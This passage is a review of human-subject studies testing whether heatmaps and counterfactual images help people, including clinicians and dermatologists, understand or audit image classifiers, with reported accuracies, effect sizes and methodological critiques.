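Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. After two cases without help, they saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see image-based explanations.

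Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Model's predictions | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true benefit could be zero, and even a 7.2-point gain would not make up for the harm the biased predictions did.

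The explanations often contained evidence of the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the clinician still has to infer from a highlighted bone that the model is using age, and then decide how much to discount the prediction.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from May 2026, rated only eight of the clinical studies it covers (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read the same 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Adding the heatmaps did not improve accuracy significantly, even though the surgeons were then reading the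 scans for the third time.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a much larger benefit. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they needed about 25% less time. But a second look at the same images would probably be faster and more accurate even without heatmaps. A heatmap can also reveal where the model suspects a tumour, so some of the gain may come from the model's prediction rather than its explanation. The study could have separated out these effects by showing half of the images with heatmaps first and by also testing the radiologists with the prediction alone.

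Other clinical studies measure only what experts think of the heatmaps. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, also from 2026, experts reported more trust in the model in 86.7% of their evaluations after seeing the Grad-CAM heatmaps. More trust isn't necessarily good, since the clinicians who followed the biased model would have done better to trust it less.

### Automatic scores and human performance

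Most developers compare heatmaps by automatic scores, such as deletion or the hit rate, because studies with people are slow and expensive. These scores would be a good substitute for such studies if they predicted which heatmaps help people.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* They analysed data from 166 people with degrees in information technology, each of whom saw heatmaps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with heatmaps. They then estimated what percentage of the class's pictures ResNet-50 classifies correctly, and predicted which of six further pictures it would classify correctly.

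| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | lower | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions for single pictures | lower | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion | lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion | higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the heatmap inside the object's box | higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

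Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than LIME or Guided Backpropagation users. They also predicted its individual answers significantly better than LIME users, but not significantly better than Guided Backpropagation users. The differences were small, and no group worked without heatmaps, so it is unclear whether Grad-CAM helped people or just confused them less than the other methods did. The three groups didn't differ significantly in trust or satisfaction, so people's opinions of the heatmaps would not have shown which ones worked best.

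Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic scores, including deletion, so a developer who chose by these scores would have picked a method that was less useful to people.

Kares and colleagues also looked at whether better scores went with better estimates within each method. For Grad-CAM, people's estimates were better when more of the heatmap lay inside the object's box. They were also better when slightly altering the picture changed the heatmap more, although developers usually regard this sensitivity as a flaw. These patterns are hard to interpret because they rest on only 12 classes, and the classes whose accuracy was easy to guess might have had a particular kind of heatmap by coincidence.

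Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison picture by picture, using 150 correctly classified pictures from each dataset. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations of three localization scores with people's accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. The correlations were close to zero for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on both datasets. People often made the right decision even when the heatmap hardly overlapped the object. Kares and colleagues report that HIVE, another evaluation with human participants, also found that localization scores don't indicate how well people can judge whether predictions are correct.

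These results don't prove that faithfulness is irrelevant to usefulness, because deletion and localization are poor measures of faithfulness.

### Why the studies disagree

The study by Colin and colleagues shows most directly how much the usefulness of heatmaps depends on the task. With the same procedure, Grad-CAM improved accuracy by 21 percentage points for huskies and wolves and lowered it by 6 points, though not significantly, for foxes. The most useful method also differed between tasks. Plain gradients were among the least useful for huskies and wolves, with a utility of 1.06, and among the most useful for leaves, with 1.13. A result for one kind of heatmap on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about other heatmaps or datasets.

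How much heatmaps seem to help can depend on the baseline. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, people with heatmaps did up to 8 points better than the classifier alone, but only up to 4 points better than people who saw the classifier's confidence. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians did 4.4 points better with the standard model's predictions and explanations than with no help, but the predictions alone gave most of that gain.

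The mix of right and wrong answers also matters. In the study of cats and horses, the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 pictures, so someone who always predicted that it would do so would have been right 71% of the time, more often than the average participant in either group. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, about two thirds of the labels were wrong, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dog breeds. People tend to expect a classifier to be right, which leads them to make more mistakes in such tests than it would in everyday use.

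Some of the studies that seem to disagree found similar effects, though on different tasks. In Im and colleagues' blurring task, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps with the examples did 6.2 points better than people without heatmaps, but the difference was not significant. In the study of cats and horses, the gain was 5.6 points and just significant. The blurring study was the smaller of the two, and it was too small to detect an effect of that size.

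In both the husky and hospital experiments, the explanation pointed to something plainly irrelevant, but only the people judging huskies and wolves made good use of it. Small samples don't explain this difference. The people judging huskies and wolves saw the same shortcut in 15 examples, and their only task was to work out the classifier's rule. The clinicians saw three cases from the biased model, mixed with three from a sound one, while trying to diagnose a patient. Practice with more examples of the bias might have helped the clinicians, but their experiment did not test this.

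## Whether counterfactual images help people

Heatmaps didn't help people predict how a classifier would sort kit foxes and red foxes, perhaps because a highlighted ear doesn't show what about the ear matters. A counterfactual image would show the ear changing, so it should be more useful in such cases. Few researchers have tested this with people, and their results depend heavily on what they compared the counterfactuals with.

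### Two invented animals

Sixt and colleagues asked whether explanations help people learn more about a classifier than looking at pictures and the classifier's answers does. To check people's conclusions, they needed a classifier whose behavior they could measure. They wrote Two4Two, a program that draws two kinds of abstract animal, called Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. One pair of legs is always extended, while the other sits further inward on a Peeky and further outward on a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the position of this second pair is at most 0.52 for Peekies and at least 0.48 for Stretchies, so between these values the legs don't identify the animal.

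The researchers planted two biases. Among animals with ambiguous legs, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped the classifier tell them apart. Among animals with clear legs, most Peekies had cubic blocks and most Stretchies had round ones, but block shape did not help when the legs were ambiguous. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

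To find out which biases the classifier had learned, Sixt and colleagues redrew pictures with only one attribute changed, then ran the classifier again.

| Attribute | Decisions flipped | R² | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 | relevant |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | relevant |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 | relevant |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.00 | irrelevant |
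| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.01 | irrelevant |

R² measures how well a straight line predicts the change in the class score from the change in the attribute. Making an animal redder moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background moved it unpredictably. This is why the researchers counted shape as relevant and bending as irrelevant. But the two flipped almost the same number of decisions, so someone could reasonably have considered bending relevant.

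### Counterfactuals against a grid of pictures

The baseline was a grid of 50 ordinary pictures in five columns, sorted by class score from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy. Anyone with access to a classifier's scores can make such a grid. The counterfactual group saw the same layout, but each row showed one animal edited to get five different scores. The researchers made these edits by running the invertible network backward. A third group saw concept explanations, which highlight the parts of several pictures that produce similar activity inside the network.

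The grid of ordinary pictures left room for other methods to do better. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) showed 30 people a larger version of the grid for an earlier classifier, and 43% noticed that the classifier used colour. In a preliminary study for the 2022 paper, 49% noticed this.

For the main study, Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people with academic degrees, 80 for each kind of explanation. After tutorial videos and comprehension tests, participants rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier and earned a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstandings. The table gives the share of correct answers among the remaining 192; guessing would give 50%.

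| Attribute | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The researchers had predicted that counterfactuals would outperform the sorted pictures, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals made the leg position and the colour bias significantly easier to identify, but led significantly more people to misjudge the background. The researchers had not planned these single-attribute comparisons in advance, but they corrected for the number of tests.

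The exclusions may slightly favour the counterfactuals. Sixt and colleagues removed 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals but only 9 of the 80 who saw sorted pictures. If counterfactuals are harder to understand, leaving out the people who misunderstood them makes them look more helpful than they are.

Participants given concept explanations did worse than guessing. Many expected the explanation to highlight a relevant attribute completely and in every picture. One dismissed the legs as irrelevant because the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal. Heatmaps also make it hard to tell which attribute matters, because an animal's colour and the shape of its blocks occupy the same pixels, but the study did not include heatmaps.

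### How people misread the edits

The mistakes about the background came from a tiny change in the pictures. In their written answers, 29 people in the counterfactual group reported no change in the background and correctly called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change; 12 of them concluded that the background mattered, and 9 thought the change was too slight to count.

To check who was right about the pictures, Sixt and colleagues trained a second network on unbiased drawings to estimate each attribute's value. Along a row of counterfactuals, the background changed by an average of 0.045 on a scale of about 0 to 1. Leg position changed by 0.66, block shape by 0.62 and animal colour by 0.44.

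These figures also show that a viewer who judged importance by the size of the visible change would rank the attributes wrongly. Block shape changed almost as much as leg position, although leg position flipped more than ten times as many decisions when the researchers changed it alone. Shape also changed more than colour, which mattered more to the classifier. The study's yes-or-no questions could not detect this kind of mistake.

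Some people in all three groups expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture. One participant with the sorted pictures saw blue animals of both types and decided colour was irrelevant, because otherwise each type "would be in one color". Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others treated colour as a tendency with exceptions, which helped them cope with the contradictory pictures.

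### Counterfactuals against heatmaps

The most favourable result comes from a study that compared counterfactual images directly with heatmaps. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and a GAN to translate X-rays between the two classes. During training, they penalised the GAN for edits that did not change the classifier's prediction. With this penalty, 94.7% of edits changed the prediction, compared with 37.8% without it.

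The researchers analysed the answers of 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw either counterfactual images, LIME heatmaps or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) heatmaps. They looked at 12 X-rays, half of them misclassified, and predicted the classifier's answer for each. A slider blended the X-ray into its explanation.

People with counterfactuals predicted the answers better than people with LRP or LIME heatmaps, by about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. They were also more satisfied with the explanations and more confident in their correct predictions, but not in their wrong ones. They trusted the system more than LRP users did, but their trust did not differ significantly from that of LIME users.

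However, the counterfactual was visible while people made their predictions, and it usually revealed the classifier's answer. If the lungs became clearer as the slider moved, the classifier had probably answered "pneumonia", because most edits led to the opposite answer. Participants were told the classifier's answer after each X-ray, so they could quickly learn this rule. Heatmaps didn't provide this clue because they tended to mark similar parts of the lungs for both answers. In the fox study, people had to predict answers for new pictures without any explanation, which is a better test of what they had learned.

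Mertes and colleagues also asked participants to describe what the classifier used to make its decisions, and scored the descriptions by whether they mentioned cloudy areas in the lungs. The counterfactual group again did best, while people with heatmaps often named organs or regions such as the abdomen. Mertes and colleagues assumed that the classifier used cloudiness, because it defined the pneumonia class in the training data. But the GAN learned from the same data, so it might well have drawn cloudier lungs even if the classifier partly relied on something else. The descriptions may therefore show that people understood the GAN's edits rather than the classifier.

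The comparison also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the counterfactuals helped people or the heatmaps confused them. It doesn't show how radiologists would do either. The researchers made the edits strong so that laypeople could see them, and they suspect that experts would find them exaggerated.

### Counterfactuals against no explanation

The same group added the missing comparison two years later, with a different task. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) used a classifier that sorts small grey pictures of shoes into ankle boots and sneakers. They divided 131 people into four groups, which saw no explanation, counterfactuals, "alterfactuals" or both kinds of image. An alterfactual changes a picture as much as possible without changing the classifier's answer or moving the picture closer to the boundary between the classes. For example,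 it might change a boot's colour and the width of its shaft, which suggests that neither matters to the classifier.

Participants predicted the classifier's answers for eight shoes, four of which it had misclassified. People who saw counterfactuals were more accurate than people who saw no explanations by 0.28 standard deviations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). With about 33 people per group, the true effect could be anything from slightly harmful to quite helpful. Accuracy rose significantly with alterfactuals alone, by 0.79 standard deviations, and with alterfactuals and counterfactuals together, by 0.97.

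In principle, people could also have inferred the answer from these counterfactuals, since each one belonged to the other class of shoe. The edits were small, so people may have overlooked them or struggled to interpret them. If so, keeping edits minimal, as the definition of a counterfactual requires, can make them less useful to laypeople.

Mertes and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups when they asked participants which features the classifier used in general. People without explanations already identified the relevant features well, probably because they knew how boots differ from sneakers. The three groups with explanations didn't differ significantly in satisfaction either, although they did in accuracy.

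### Recognising an edit

Other studies test whether people can see what an edit changes, which is necessary but not sufficient for understanding the classifier. In *Explaining in Style*, participants watched short animations of StylEx edits and had to pick the one that showed the same attribute as two examples. They were right 98% of the time for a classifier of perceived age and 93% for cats and dogs, compared with 85% and 65% for an earlier method of finding attributes in a GAN. For diseased leaves, they were right about 91% of the time with both methods.

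In a second test, people described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the attribute that most affected the age classifier. A person who can name a change can then ask whether the classifier should respond to it. But the study had no comparison group that saw heatmaps or ordinary pictures, and nobody had to predict the classifier's outputs.

There are still few human studies of diffusion-based counterfactuals, and most don't test whether the images help people understand a classifier. *DiG IN Diffusion Guidance* (2024) compares its edits with those of DVCE. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* tests whether edited retinal images look real to eye specialists, who could hardly tell them from genuine ones. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (2025) reports that edits helped people distinguish similar categories, in a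 project that covers retinal diseases, black holes and butterflies. That is useful, but people can learn to recognise a butterfly without knowing how a classifier recognises it. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025) comes closest to testing explanations, with a user study that compares its method, DiffEx, with Grad-CAM and StylEx.

### Dermatologists audit five classifiers

Counterfactuals can also help experts look for faults in a classifier. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. Two came from the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and two, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, came from academic research. The fifth was a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition.

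The researchers used ordinary clinical photographs and dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying skin scope. They trained a separate GAN for each classifier and type of image. From each original, the GAN made a "benign" and a "malignant" version, which the classifier placed on opposite sides of its threshold. Comparing these two versions with each other, rather than with the original, helps avoid mistaking changes the GAN makes to every image for reasons behind the classifier's decision.

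Two dermatologists discarded pictures with visible flaws. The researchers kept only originals whose edits passed for all five classifiers, which left 92 clinical photographs and 100 dermoscopic images. Each original had one pair per classifier, for a total of 960 pairs. The dermatologists then independently judged which picture in each pair looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed. They didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which version was meant to be malignant. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take one person about 24 hours.

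Many of their findings made medical sense. For every classifier, the most frequent difference was how dark the growth was. The classifiers usually associated darker growths with malignancy, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment patterns, more colours or a blue-white veil over the growth.

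The classifiers also used cues outside the growth. Hair on the surrounding skin usually came with a benign prediction in dermoscopic images. Scanoma misclassified a harmless growth as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves. Pinker skin made some classifiers more likely to predict "benign" and others more likely to predict "malignant", and the competition classifier also responded to darker images and cooler colours. DeGrave and colleagues consider this dependence on lighting and colour balance almost certainly undesirable, because a different camera could change the diagnosis.

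In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was consistently associated with predictions of malignancy. The classifiers' predictions may differ for patients with dark skin, or they may depend on shadows and exposure. The edits can't separate these explanations because the GAN may change skin tone and lighting together.

The researchers checked one finding without the GAN by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed formula and running the classifiers again. A pinker tint moved DeepDerm's outputs towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. This confirms that colour balance affects the classifiers' outputs on real images. The researchers had no reliable way to change most other attributes, such as pigment patterns, separately, so the counterfactuals are the only evidence for those findings.

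How often the dermatologists noted a cue doesn't measure how much it affects the classifier's output. They may have noted a cue often because the GAN generates it easily or because it is easy to see, and they could have missed a faint pattern with a large effect. Discarding flawed pictures may also have removed cues that the GAN generates badly.

Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, argues in the University of Washington Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that heatmaps are sufficient for many purposes but unsuited to dermatology, where the important attributes can overlap and appear as textures and tones. That is plausible for a pink tint spread across the whole image. But the audit didn't have a second group of dermatologists use heatmaps, or real photographs sorted by score, so it doesn't show how many of the same cues such a group would have found.
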